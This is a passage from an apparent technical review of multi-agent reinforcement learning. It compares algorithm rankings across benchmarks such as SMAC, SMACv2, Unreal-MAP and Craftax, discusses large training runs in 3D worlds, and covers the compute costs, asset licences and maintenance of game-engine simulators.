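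Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) reported stronger results for MAPPO in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. MAPPO and IPPO are both based on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a single-agent method. Their best version of MAPPO matched or beat QMIX's median win rate on all 23 SMAC maps. The gap was small on most maps but large on a few, such as 27 marines against 30, where MAPPO won 94% of battles and QMIX 39%. In six Google Research Football scenarios, MAPPO succeeded in 66% to 95% of attempts and QMIX in 3% to 16%. The two were about equal in the particle tasks.

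Rutherford and colleagues reached a similar result with their JAX environments. When they pooled results from nine SMAX maps, five Overcooked kitchens and two particle tasks, with 10 seeds per task, PPO methods clearly outperformed value-based Q-learning methods. Pooling gives a stable average, but it can hide tasks where the order reverses. The group also left out the two SMAX maps with more than 10 units, because the Q-learning methods store past experience and would have needed too much graphics memory. MAPPO tends to do well in large teams, so the pooled result may understate its lead.

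In the most extensive of these comparisons, *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have tuned their algorithms to SMAC and football, two games in which a team faces scripted opponents. They tested 11 algorithms on tasks without opponents. EOI, EMC and MASER, which add rewards for exploration and had done very well on SMAC or football, mostly did worse than older baselines and sometimes learned nothing. On a 30 × 30 foraging board with seven agents, MAA2C scored 0.71 and MAPPO 0.57, while none of these three scored above 0.04. SMAC runs on a commercial game, so this is evidence that doing well in a game engine doesn't guarantee doing well in a grid world.

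Rankings also changed within a single particle task in the same study, which ran Spread with four, five and eight agents. QPLEX came first of 11 algorithms with four agents and last with eight. Of the 55 pairs of algorithms, 26 kept their order between those two versions and 29 swapped, so $\tau$ is about −0.05. Some of the swaps are noise, since four of the eight-agent scores lie within half a percent of one another. Still, a change in ranking between a grid world and an engine task is weak evidence of the engine's effect, because doubling the number of agents in one particle task can change the ranking this much.

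### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

| Question | Unreal-MAP | Simpler benchmarks | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does MAPPO beat value-based methods in larger teams? | Yes, with 50 and 100 vehicles | Yes, in Spread with eight agents and foraging with five to eight | Yes |
| Does it help if all agents share one network? | Yes, for policy gradient methods | Yes, on average, except in matrix games | Yes |
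| Does QPLEX beat QMIX? | Yes | Often, but not in Spread with eight agents or on some boards | Partly |
| Does HAPPO beat MAPPO? | Not with mixed vehicles, but yes against scripted rival teams | In the warehouse with four robots, but not in foraging or Spread | Depends on the task in both |
| Do value-based methods win when rewards are rare? | Yes | Not in the warehouse or on large foraging boards | No |
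| Which method wins when three teams compete? | HATRPO against scripts, QPLEX against MAPPO teams | Not tested | Unknown |

The most useful result here is that MAPPO does better than value-based methods with large teams, because this holds in several games that have little else in common. The agreement is limited, since eight agents in a particle world are very different from 100 vehicles. MAPPO probably does better because its critic only has to estimate how well the team is doing, while value-based methods must learn how the agents' values combine, which gets harder as agents are added.

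The rankings reverse most clearly when rewards are rare. In Monster Crisis, value-based methods did better than policy gradient methods. In the warehouse, which also rewards only a completed job, the value-based method QMIX learned nothing. Hu and colleagues think that value decomposition works well when a team reward is hard to divide among agents, but Papoudakis and colleagues argue that it needs fairly frequent rewards, because an agent can't learn its share of a reward that is almost always zero.

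Training budgets may account for some of the difference. Value-based methods are off-policy, meaning they store old experience and learn from it repeatedly, while policy gradient methods mostly learn from fresh experience and then discard it. To compensate, Papoudakis and colleagues gave the policy gradient methods ten times as many steps (40 million instead of 4 million in the warehouse). Hu and colleagues appear to have trained every algorithm for the same number of episodes, which favours methods that reuse experience.

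But the training budget can't be the whole explanation. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave every algorithm 40 million steps on harder versions of the warehouse, and QMIX still scored about zero. QPLEX did better, averaging 11.7 with four robots in the smallest warehouse, against 17.1 for MAPPO. The group cites results like this against the claim that value decomposition needs frequent rewards, and they do show that it can work without them, though not reliably. QPLEX's margin of error was 10.8, so it probably learned well with some seeds and hardly at all with others.

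The tasks also differ in how easily a team can succeed by accident. In Monster Crisis, every agent knows where the monster is, and all eight need to do roughly the same thing. A warehouse robot sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it and has to find the right shelf, load it and carry it to a workstation before it gets any reward. At the easier Monster Crisis levels, random play may produce an occasional win, and a method that stores experience can learn from that win many times. This explanation is a guess, which could be tested with a board version of Monster Crisis that has the same observations and rewards. If QPLEX still won on the board, the engine would not be the cause of the reversal.

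### Camera images and the choice of algorithm

The agents in these comparisons received numbers, so the results don't show how camera images affect a ranking. Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran three games with colour images. In Pistonball, a row of pistons moves a ball to the left. In Cooperative Pong, two differently shaped paddles must keep a ball in play. In Entombed Cooperative, two players move through a scrolling maze. A pretrained, frozen image network, ResNet18, turned each image into a short list of numbers for the policy.

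| Algorithm | Pistonball | Cooperative Pong | Entombed Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 991.6 | 199.6 | 8.0 |
| QPLEX | 991.5 | 197.8 | 8.0 |
| MAPPO | 990.7 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| MAA2C | 990.8 | −0.3 | 6.6 |
| HAPPO | 983.6 | 25.6 | 8.0 |

QMIX and QPLEX nearly solved Cooperative Pong, while the two policy gradient methods that had been most consistent elsewhere barely learned it. The group judged that every algorithm failed at Entombed Cooperative. In Pistonball, the choice between these algorithms hardly mattered, but the choice of image network did. When MAA2C trained its image network from scratch, its score fell from 991 to 847, and training took 16 days instead of under five.

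This is weak evidence about engines. The games are two-dimensional, and the group didn't train the same algorithms on versions with numerical observations, so MAPPO's failure in Pong could be due to the rules just as easily as the images. The Pistonball test does suggest that comparing algorithms on camera images partly measures how well each one works with a particular image network.

### How the studies differ

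| Study | Hyperparameters | Training budget | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | One shared set for all tasks | Appears equal in episodes | 5 or more |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | Searched on one task per environment | Ten times more steps for policy gradient methods | 5 |
| Yu and colleagues | Equally large searches for MAPPO and QMIX | Equal, up to 10 million steps on SMAC | 10 on particles, 6 on SMAC and football |
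| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Defaults or the original authors' settings | Equal, 5 to 100 million steps | 5 |

Each of these choices can favour one algorithm. Yu and colleagues argue that PPO had a poor reputation in MARL partly because people used settings from single-agent problems, which often work badly with several agents. In their own experiments, they tuned MAPPO as much as its rivals. Papadopoulos and colleagues used default settings, so their results partly reflect how good those defaults are, though they report that early trials showed no significant differences between settings.

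How a study measures success also matters. Hu et al. and Yu et al. use win rates in battles. Papoudakis et al. use total reward, and warn that a higher reward on SMAC doesn't always mean more wins.

Five seeds are often too few to separate algorithms whose runs either succeed or fail completely. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' test, QMIX scored 300 with a margin of 300 in one Overcooked kitchen. In the same kitchen, MAA2C scored 488 and MAPPO 0.3, although the two algorithms are closely related and scored almost the same in an easier kitchen. Overcooked is one of the simplest environments in the field, so this instability can occur without a realistic simulator.

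*Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) extends a survival game that runs in JAX. In its cooperative version, a miner, a forager and a warrior have to trade because only the forager can gather food and water and only the miner can collect stone and ore. The agents received lists of 8,728 numbers, and each algorithm trained for a billion steps with three seeds. MAPPO learned fastest at first and its agents traded the most, but it finished slightly below IPPO and PQN, a value-based method.

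Al Omari and colleagues conclude that popular MARL methods are overfitted to a few environments. Papadopoulos and colleagues' findings are consistent with this, but Al Omari's experiment is weak evidence for it because the three final scores were close. Al Omari's group also took its PPO settings from the single-agent game and ran MAPPO on fewer parallel copies to save memory. Adding a reward for keeping up food and water noticeably improved MAPPO, which suggests that MAPPO's main difficulty was connecting hunger with much earlier decisions.

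### StarCraft battles without looking

A benchmark that runs on a detailed commercial game can still be a poor test. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained agents on the original SMAC maps, giving each agent only the current step number and its own ID. Such a policy is "open-loop", meaning it can learn which action to take at each step but can't react to anything that happens in the battle.

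If every battle starts the same way and the same actions always have the same effects, an open-loop policy can be optimal, because each agent only has to replay a good sequence of moves. SMAC is close to this situation, since its maps always use the same units in the same starting positions and the remaining randomness is small.

The blind version of MAPPO won as often as the sighted version on four maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z. On others, such as 27 marines against 30, it did clearly worse but still won often. Ellis and colleagues found only four maps on which neither MAPPO nor QMIX could learn a good blind policy. High scores on the other maps are weak evidence that agents have learned to respond to an enemy or to one another.

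The group also tried to predict the team value of trained QMIX agents after hiding all information about the battle. The average error was below 12% of the mean value on all but one of the maps tested. So even agents that could observe the battle had learned values that depended mostly on how much time had passed.

SMACv2, the repaired benchmark, runs on the same StarCraft II engine but randomises unit types and starting positions in each battle, sometimes with the learning team surrounded. It also bases units' sight and attack ranges on the real game instead of giving every unit the same fixed values. Blind policies failed on every map after these changes. An optional challenge hides each enemy from every agent except the first to see it, so teammates must infer the enemy's position from that agent's behaviour. Both MAPPO and QMIX did badly at this.

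The repair also changed the ranking. Yu and colleagues had found that MAPPO matched or beat QMIX on every SMAC map, but on SMACv2, QMIX was generally as good or better. It was far ahead in two battles between Protoss armies, including one with 20 units on each side, an exception to the pattern for large teams. Ellis and colleagues ran only three seeds for 10 million steps, and MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped. The two studies also used different code, but they used the same engine, so the reversal can't come from graphics or physics.

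A grid world can easily avoid this weakness. Level-Based Foraging places its food at random, so a fixed sequence of moves would rarely find it. Hu and colleagues report no blind-policy test for their Unreal tasks, though one would be easy to run by replacing each agent's observation with the step number and the agent's index.

### Why so few studies use several environments

Ellis and colleagues recommend testing on several benchmarks as a remedy, but this has been unusual. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) examined how 75 papers on cooperative MARL from 2016 to 2022 evaluated their algorithms. According to Rutherford and colleagues' summary, half of the papers used one environment and another 30% used two, which leaves about 15 papers with three or more. The two most popular environments were SMAC and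 MPE.

Slow simulators are part of the reason. Papoudakis and colleagues spent 138,916 processor-core hours on their comparison, not counting the search for hyperparameters. That is about three months on a 64-core computer. The 525 runs for Unreal-MAP, at 2.7 hours each, would take about two months one after another. Each run uses about 9% of the server's processor, so 11 could run at once and finish all 525 in five or six days. Trying 10 settings for every algorithm on every task, with one seed each, would add 1,050 runs, twice as many as the comparison needs.

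Camera images slow training much further. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, MAA2C trained for 10 million steps on a foraging board in about an hour but took almost four days for 5 million steps on the image-based games, which is very roughly 200 times as long per step. QMIX slowed only about tenfold, so it trained faster than MAA2C on the image-based games, although it had been eight times slower on the boards.

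Computing requirements don't fully explain why many groups didn't add MPE and the foraging boards to their SMAC results. Those benchmarks need so little computation that Papoudakis and colleagues ran each experiment on a single core. Papadopoulos and colleagues partly blame the standard software, which made SMAC convenient and left out most fully cooperative tasks. They released a library that adds 59 more.

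Faster environments don't always lead to more thorough studies. On one graphics card, IPPO trains for 250 million steps of cooperative Craftax in 52 minutes, or a billion in about three and a half hours. At that speed, the nine runs in Al Omari and colleagues' comparison would take little more than a day, and ten seeds per algorithm would take less than five days.

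## Large training runs in three-dimensional worlds

In most of the algorithm comparisons, each team trained for a few million to a billion steps. Between 2018 and 2021, DeepMind and OpenAI ran three much larger projects, in which agents learned to raid bases, build forts and improvise ramps.

| | Capture the Flag (2018) | Hide-and-seek (2019) | XLand (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | DeepMind Lab, on the Quake III Arena game engine | MuJoCo physics engine, no game engine | Unity game engine |
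| Players per game | 4, from a population of 30 | 2 to 6 | 2 or 3 |
| Observations | 84 × 84 colour pictures | Positions, speeds and 30 range sensors | 72 × 96 colour pictures |
| Experience | 2 billion steps per agent | 31.7 billion steps to reach the fourth of six stages | 20 billion steps per agent in one test, 700,000 different games in the main run |
| Computing | 1,920 parallel game processes | 34 hours on a distributed system | 8 TPUv3 chips per agent |

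Each project shows that a result is possible with a certain amount of resources, but it can't show that the three-dimensional world was necessary, because no group also trained its agents in a two-dimensional or grid version of the same game. The groups did simplify or remove other parts of their set-ups, which gives some idea of what the results depended on.

### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag in five-minute, two-against-two matches. A player scores by carrying the other team's flag home while their own flag is at its base. A tagged player drops any flag they hold and is sent back to their base. Each agent made 15 decisions per second, or 4,500 per match, and could not send messages to its partner.

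Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, since they received a single reward for 4,500 decisions. The group therefore gave each agent its own rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Using population-based training, it regularly compared agents, replaced losing ones with copies of better ones, and randomly changed some of the copies' rewards and learning settings.

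Each agent's two billion steps amount to about 450,000 matches, or more than four years of play. The whole population played about 3.3 million matches, which would have taken about six days if all 1,920 processes had run at normal game speed.

The agents learned to wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear and to defend their own base. Midway through training they often followed a teammate, but they mostly stopped doing so later. In a version without opponents, a pair of agents captured 37 flags per match, compared with 14 for the game's scripted bots.

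Forty people with experience of first-person games then played in mixed tournaments with the agents, on maps that neither had seen. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of people. The people had only two warm-up games and could not talk to each other, which probably widened the gap. The agents also had better aim, hitting with 80% of their tags against 48% for people. With their accuracy reduced to the human level, the agents still won more games against scripted bots than people did, but their average margin in flags was about the same.

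Two professional game testers who could talk to each other did better. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, they won consistently by learning and avoiding the agents' usual routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of matches and drew 6%.

The tournament used the indoor maps, which are flat. The map generator places rooms on a 17 × 17 grid and connects them with a maze algorithm, so a grid world could use the same layouts. The outdoor maps have hills, rocks and cacti, but people never played against the agents on them. The main result therefore depended on first-person vision and aiming, and hardly at all on terrain.

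### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an area with random walls, two ramps and up to nine boxes. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Hiders get 1 point per step if no seeker sees any of them and lose 1 otherwise, while seekers get the opposite. For the first 40% of each 240-step episode, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

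| Stage | New strategy | Episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run | Few |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps far from their fort | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to the fort ("box surfing") | About 380 million |
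| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | Later |

Each strategy created a new problem for the other team, a process the group calls an autocurriculum. Other agents' changing behaviour is usually an obstacle in MARL, but here it kept both teams learning.

The fifth stage took about 91 billion steps. In the run the group timed, the fourth stage took 132 million episodes over 34 hours, or about 260,000 steps per second. At the 6,900 steps per second that Shacklett and colleagues measured for this version on a 32-thread processor, simulation alone would have needed about 38 such processors. Runs with a quarter of the normal batch of experience per update never converged, and agents whose critic received only their own observations never got past the third stage.

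Baker and colleagues also simplified the world step by step and counted the stages that still appeared:

| Players per team | Boxes | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | None | 4 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | 2 |

The physics was the same in all four versions. With random walls, even one hider and one seeker went through the whole sequence, but without walls they never learned to build forts. So detailed physics was not enough. The varied layouts made a large difference, and a grid world can generate those with little computation.

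Baker and colleagues retrained their hide-and-seek agents on five new single-agent tasks rather than testing them against people. They compared these agents with others that started from scratch or had trained to explore. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and scored higher on two memory and navigation tasks and on a task that involved placing boxes on marked sites. They learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch on the task closest to fort building, enclosing a cylinder with boxes. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from the last. The group suspects that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse.

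### XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) presents XLand, a set of worlds and games built with the Unity framework that Ward and colleagues describe. XLand's rules change from one episode to the next, unlike those of Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek, so an agent has to read its goal and work out how to achieve it.

A task combines a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. The world contains ramps, floors at different heights, and cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs that move under simulated physics. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or temporarily removes an object or player.

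A goal is a logical formula made from 212 simple statements, such as "I am holding the yellow sphere" or "the black cube is on the blue floor". It consists of up to three options, each a list of statements that must all hold. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when statement $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r(s) = \max_i \, \min_j \, \phi_{ij}(s),$$

so the agent gets 1 in every step in which at least one option is fully satisfied. Hide-and-seek needs only one statement per player: the seeker sees the hider, or does not. With three options of three statements each, there are more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games. That number comes from the logic of the goals and would be the same on a flat board.

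Most random tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn from. Before training on a task, the system ran ten trial episodes with the agent and ten with random actions, and kept the task only if the agent did clearly better than chance but had not yet mastered it. The group trained five generations of agents, and each after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. In a test on the third generation, removing the task selection lowered the agents' 10th-percentile score, a measure of how they do on their weaker tasks, by about 65%. Using a simpler network lowered it by about 30%. The group ran no comparable test with simpler physics or graphics.

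At 50,000 steps per second, the 20 billion steps in that test would take about 4.6 days per agent. The eight TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, handled only the learning. The copies of Unity that produced 50,000 pictures per second for each agent ran on other computers.

The group tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks it had never trained on. The agent scored in 95% of them, and the rest were impossible even for a person, for example because they required an opponent to pick something up. But scoring only required satisfying the goal for at least one of 900 steps. On 42 harder, hand-designed tasks, including Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek, the agent satisfied its goal for 585 steps on average.

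Another 100 million steps of training, which took about 30 minutes, raised the agent's average score on a selection of the hand-made tasks from 39% to 77% of the highest possible score. Agents trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes averaged 9% and usually scored nothing.

In one case, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor in a world without ramps, which could not happen in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. The throw may have been lucky, and the agent failed tasks that needed several ramps. It also fell into chasms it couldn't leave, because its training worlds had no chasms.

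The agent needed 30 minutes of extra training before it lured a player onto a particular floor by having the player follow it. In a game modelled on Chicken, where each player can cooperate or try to dominate, agents cooperated more with copies of themselves as training went on, and tried harder to dominate weaker, earlier versions.

### Which behaviours needed three dimensions

No group published a grid version of its game, so the last column below is a judgement from the rules of each game.

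| Behaviour | What it relied on | Could a grid world include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the enemy base, defending a base | Layout and visibility | Yes, on the same maze |
| Quick, accurate tagging | Continuous angles and reaction time | Only roughly |
| Blocking a doorway with a box | Solid objects that block sight | Yes |
| Climbing into a fort with a ramp | Height | Yes, with height levels and a climbing rule |
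| Box surfing | How the simulator applies force to an agent | Only if the designer adds it as a rule |
| Propping up a slab as a ramp | Falling objects and the freeze gadget | Only if the designer adds it as a rule |
| Keeping a ball from rolling down a slope | Rolling and contact | Only crudely |

Box surfing was possible because an agent could push itself along without touching the ground, and a box it held underneath it moved too. Nobody designed the strategy, and it surprised Baker and colleagues, who had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The best argument for physics in these projects is probably that a physics engine combines a few general rules in ways the designer may not foresee, while a grid world's designer has to write a rule for every interaction.

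The same freedom lets agents learn unintended strategies. Baker and colleagues treat box surfing as an exploit. It would fail in the real world because a person standing on a box can't drag it along. Some hiders also ran out of the play area behind a shield of boxes until the group added a penalty for leaving. Truong and colleagues found that robots that learn to navigate with imperfect physics can overfit to it in a similar way.

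Stooke and colleagues point out that physical worlds also make rewarding situations rare. In one task, the agent had to put a purple cube near a black one and near a yellow one, while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. These three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations, one of which earns the reward, but only a tiny share of the cubes' possible positions produces that combination. The agent found one such arrangement by trial and error after about 50 seconds.

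This rarity doesn't require physics. If the three cubes stand on a 9 × 9 board and "near" means that two cubes share an edge, 764 of the 511,920 possible placements satisfy the goal, or one in 670. Solutions this rare make an easy logical puzzle a hard search even on a simple board.

### Cheaper worlds with many tasks

XLand's goals and tile-based worlds are easy to move to a simpler simulator. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) combines XLand's changing rules and goals with a JAX rewrite of MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds. It has a single agent that moves between cells, opens doors, and picks up and places objects. It offers millions of tasks and reaches millions of steps per second during training on graphics processors or TPUs. At one million steps per second, 20 billion steps take under six hours instead of 4.6 days.

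The grid version of XLand is meant for meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *XLand-100B* (2024), a dataset paper, explains that earlier environments for this research mostly had either very simple tasks or a small set of hard ones, because training on many varied tasks took so much computation. The grid version needs much less. It reproduces XLand's variety of tasks but not its results, because it has no other players to cooperate with and no physics that would let an agent prop up a slab.

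Multi-Agent Craftax, from Al Omari and colleagues, adds other players to Craftax. In its basic version, any number of agents gather resources, make tools and fight enemies on a two-dimensional map with nine increasingly difficult floors. With four agents, 250 million steps of IPPO training take 57 minutes on one Nvidia L40S card, or about 73,000 steps per second. At that speed, the 31.7 billion steps used to reach the first four stages of hide-and-seek would take five days on a single card.

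Although the game runs fast, MAPPO collected less than 15% of the available reward after a billion steps at every team size tested. When teams shared a reward, larger teams did worse. With individual rewards, team size made less difference, but agents in larger teams still gathered less food, water and stone, which suggests they were competing for them. A flat world with rules this varied can be very hard for current methods, but the score alone doesn't show whether its agents would develop anything like the sequence of strategies seen in hide-and-seek.

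### Runs of 2025 and 2026

Several recent projects have matched or exceeded the experience in the three older ones, using simulators built for speed instead of game engines.

| Run | World and observations | Experience | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow (2025) | Flat roads, numbers | 1 trillion agent steps | 8 graphics cards, under 10 days |
| Pictura (2026) | Box-shaped traffic, simple pictures | 50 billion agent steps | At least 28 hours at its top speed on one H100 |
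| Generals.io (2026) | Grid, numbers | About 41 billion turns | 4 H200 cards, 7 days |
| Multi-Agent Craftax (2025) | Two-dimensional map, numbers | 1 billion steps | About 4 hours at its measured speed on one L40S |
| Unreal-MAP (2025) | Unreal, numbers | Up to 10 million steps | About 9% of one server's processor, 2.7 hours |

The first two rows count each agent's decisions separately, while each step in the Craftax and Unreal-MAP rows and each turn in Generals.io includes a decision by every player. With 10 to 100 learning agents, Unreal-MAP's 10 million steps contain 100 million to one billion decisions, at most a twentieth of the 20 billion in XLand's third-generation test. These are individual projects, and larger unpublished runs in engines may exist.

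For agents that receive numerical observations, a training run of XLand's size in a game engine looks feasible today. With ten learners, 20 billion decisions would take about 22 days at Unreal-MAP's measured speed. Since such a run uses only a small part of the server, several copies running in parallel could in principle finish in two or three days.

Producing camera images makes large training runs in three-dimensional worlds computationally demanding. At 160 pictures per second, one copy of UnrealZoo would need almost four years to produce 20 billion. Supplying one learner at XLand's rate of 50,000 pictures per second would take more than 300 such copies running at full speed. UnrealZoo's pictures have 44 times as many pixels as XLand's and show much more detailed scenes, so smaller pictures of plainer worlds would be faster to produce.

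## Development work, licences and upkeep

Besides computing time, an engine simulator requires researchers to learn the engine's tools, build or buy scenes, and keep everything working as the engine changes. There is much less evidence about this work than about speed. Most figures are estimates by the people who built a platform, and none of these groups timed the same people building one task in both an engine and a simpler simulator.

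### Estimates from Unreal-MAP

Hu and colleagues estimate how long a new user of Unreal-MAP needs for each job:

| Job | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Start from a ready-made container (a package with the compiled program and its dependencies) | Minutes |
| Learn the tools for watching and recording runs | Under an hour |
| Install the Unreal editor and the group's modified engine | Two hours |
| Build new agents and maps | Up to a week |
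| Also model how physical vehicles move and act | Up to a month |

The estimates come from the people who know the platform best, not from timing newcomers. The week for new agents and maps assumes that the developer takes much of the content from Epic's online store. The month covers work inside Unreal, but apparently not setting up a motion-capture system and a fleet of vehicles. The estimates also list no time for finding a reward that agents can learn from, which can be a large part of the job. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents learned nothing until the group rewarded them for 13 kinds of event.

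Setting up a task can take minutes or a week, depending mostly on whether it fits one of the four built-in scenarios. If it does, the user can change the agents, observations and rewards in Python without opening the editor. Otherwise, the user has to work in Blueprints, connecting boxes on a screen instead of writing code. Hu and colleagues argue that Blueprints are easier to learn than C++, but concede that MARL researchers may not be used to them.

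### Buying scenes

Buying finished scenes saves most of the artistic work. Zhong and colleagues collected UnrealZoo's roughly 100 scenes from Unreal's marketplace over two years, "at a cost exceeding 10,000". Neither their paper nor its conference version gives a currency. The average would be about $100 per scene if the sum is in US dollars, or about $14 if it is in Chinese yuan, which is possible because most of the group works in Beijing. Either is far less than an artist would charge to make a scene from scratch.

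After buying the scenes, the group added its interface and characters to each one and marked by hand which surfaces in the city maps were for pedestrians and which for vehicles. The group doesn't report how long this took.

Under the marketplace licence, buyers may distribute the scenes inside a finished program but may not publish the editable files. Zhong and colleagues therefore release UnrealZoo as packaged programs for Windows, Linux and macOS. Users can run these without knowing Unreal and can change whatever the Python interface exposes, including the number of characters, their appearance, the cameras and the rewards.

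Researchers without a scene's editable files can't open it in the editor to widen a doorway or remove a staircase. This makes it harder to test whether realism matters. To separate the effect of a scene's layout from that of its detail, they would want a plain copy with the same walls and obstacles, which is much easier to make from the editable files. To get those files, they have to buy the scene, if it is still on sale, and repeat the integration work.

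Packaging a simulator lets everyone run exactly the same program, which is better for replication than rebuilding a scene from a description. But if the program contains a bug or stops working on newer computers, only the original group can easily fix it.

Other Unreal projects have the same constraint. *WorldAuditBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can find faults in 3D worlds, will release its Unreal scenes as runnable packages, without the project's source files or separate copies of the purchased assets. *SimWorld-Robotics* (2025) describes a city simulator whose assets all came from the same marketplace. *AeroGround* (2026), a benchmark for teams of air and ground vehicles, lists the licence terms of each asset. Most are under Epic's content or marketplace licence, but at least one has a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and altered versions.

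Some licences also restrict AI uses. *BEDLAM2.0* (2025), a dataset of computer-generated people in motion, warns that some of its purchased 3D environments may carry a "no-GenAI" restriction and leaves it to users to check. This restriction may not affect a team that only trains agents to walk through a scene, but it could affect anyone who records play in the scene to train a video model as a simulator.

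Free assets avoid most of these problems. The browser-based scenes in WorldAuditBench include objects their makers placed in the public domain and code under the MIT licence, which lets others change and redistribute it if they keep the copyright notice.

Hu and colleagues call Unreal fully open source, but AeroGround lists it under Epic Games' own licence agreement. Researchers can read and modify the source code, but only on Epic's conditions. Epic charges royalties on games and applications that contain engine code and are licensed to outside users, and it has further rules for commercial users with revenue above $1 million a year. Most academic groups will never owe anything, but a company that wants to sell a simulator has to account for the royalties.

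### Packaging for repeatable experiments

Ward and colleagues at DeepMind also distributed their Unity environments as sealed packages, but to make experiments repeatable rather than because of a licence. They followed the model of Docker, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run so that it behaves the same way on different computers. OpenAI had already used Docker for its Universe platform, where agents controlled programs through a general remote-desktop connection. Ward and colleagues replaced that connection with their own set of messages, which they found more efficient and reliable.

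An agent first asks the server to create a world, with settings such as which scene to load. It then joins that world, perhaps as a member of a particular team, and the server replies with a list of the available actions and observations. From then on, the agent sends its actions and the server returns the observations the agent requested. The server sends exactly one response to every request.

Several agents can connect to one world, so results could depend on whose message arrives first or how fast each program runs. To prevent this, the server queues the agents' requests and handles them only at a fixed point between changes to the world. Each request also specifies whether the world must advance before the next request, must stay still, or may do either. Agents can compute in parallel without changing the order of events.

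The sealed design makes experiments easy to repeat but the world hard to change. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that their system may not be the best choice for putting trained agents back into a game.

A researcher who uses several engines also has to learn several ways of connecting to them. La, Muralidhara and colleagues at Amazon tried to solve this with *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022), a toolkit with a single Python interface and a separate "bridge" to each simulator. In tests on three simple single-agent tasks, agents learned about as well through the toolkit as without it. But at publication it had bridges only for the Gym library and ROS, a standard robotics system, while those for Unity and Unreal were still planned.

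### Controlling Unreal from Python

According to Roberts and colleagues, Unreal is awkward for AI researchers because the engine has more than 10 million lines of code and some simulators need their own modified copy of all of it. Whoever maintains such a copy has to carry the changes over to each new engine version or stay on an old one. Hu and colleagues face this choice with Unreal-MAP, because they rewrote parts of the engine to handle large teams. UnrealZoo depends on volunteers for some of its upkeep, and Zhong and colleagues thank the developers who keep UnrealCV, the plugin it is built on, working with recent engine versions.

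Unreal stores Blueprints in its own binary format, so the usual tools for comparing two versions of a program or merging two people's changes don't work on them. AI coding assistants, which read and write text, also handle them poorly. Unreal's editor has a built-in Python environment, but it is meant for automating content creation and can't control a finished application.

SPEAR, the group's Python library, avoids this by using Unreal's reflection system, the engine's catalogue of its own classes, functions and variables. Python sends a function's name as text, and SPEAR looks up the function in the catalogue and calls it, so the group doesn't have to write connecting code for each one. SPEAR gives access to more than 14,000 functions, while earlier Unreal simulators offer hundreds. Developers can make a new C++ function available by adding a one-word label to its declaration, without changing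 SPEAR itself.

SPEAR works as a plugin, so it doesn't need a modified engine or a special scene. Adding it to a project takes one line in the project file. Researchers who have only a packaged program, such as a scene from UnrealZoo, can't add it this way because they don't have the project file.

The many engine functions available are not easy to use. Roberts and colleagues deliberately avoid building in concepts for a particular field, so users have to know which functions they need and define observations, rewards and episodes themselves. Unreal-MAP gives access to far less of the engine but supplies such concepts, which makes it quicker to start with for tasks that resemble its examples.

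### Unity in the nine-engine review

Kaup and colleagues rated Unity and eight physics engines, including MuJoCo, PyBullet and Brax, on a four-point scale. Only Unity got the top mark for creating agents' bodies, creating environments and its stock of ready-made environments. It also did well on documentation, which they found extensive and easy to follow.

The group found ML-Agents convenient only when the whole training process stays inside Unity, and it describes significant hurdles in connecting a Unity environment to existing Python code. Unity also got a low mark for simulating bodies with many joints. Setting up a scene with several agents is easy, but the group expects running it efficiently to be harder than with a single agent. It notes that DeepMind used its own software instead of ML-Agents for demanding work in Unity, an approach that teams with fewer resources may not be able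 to copy.

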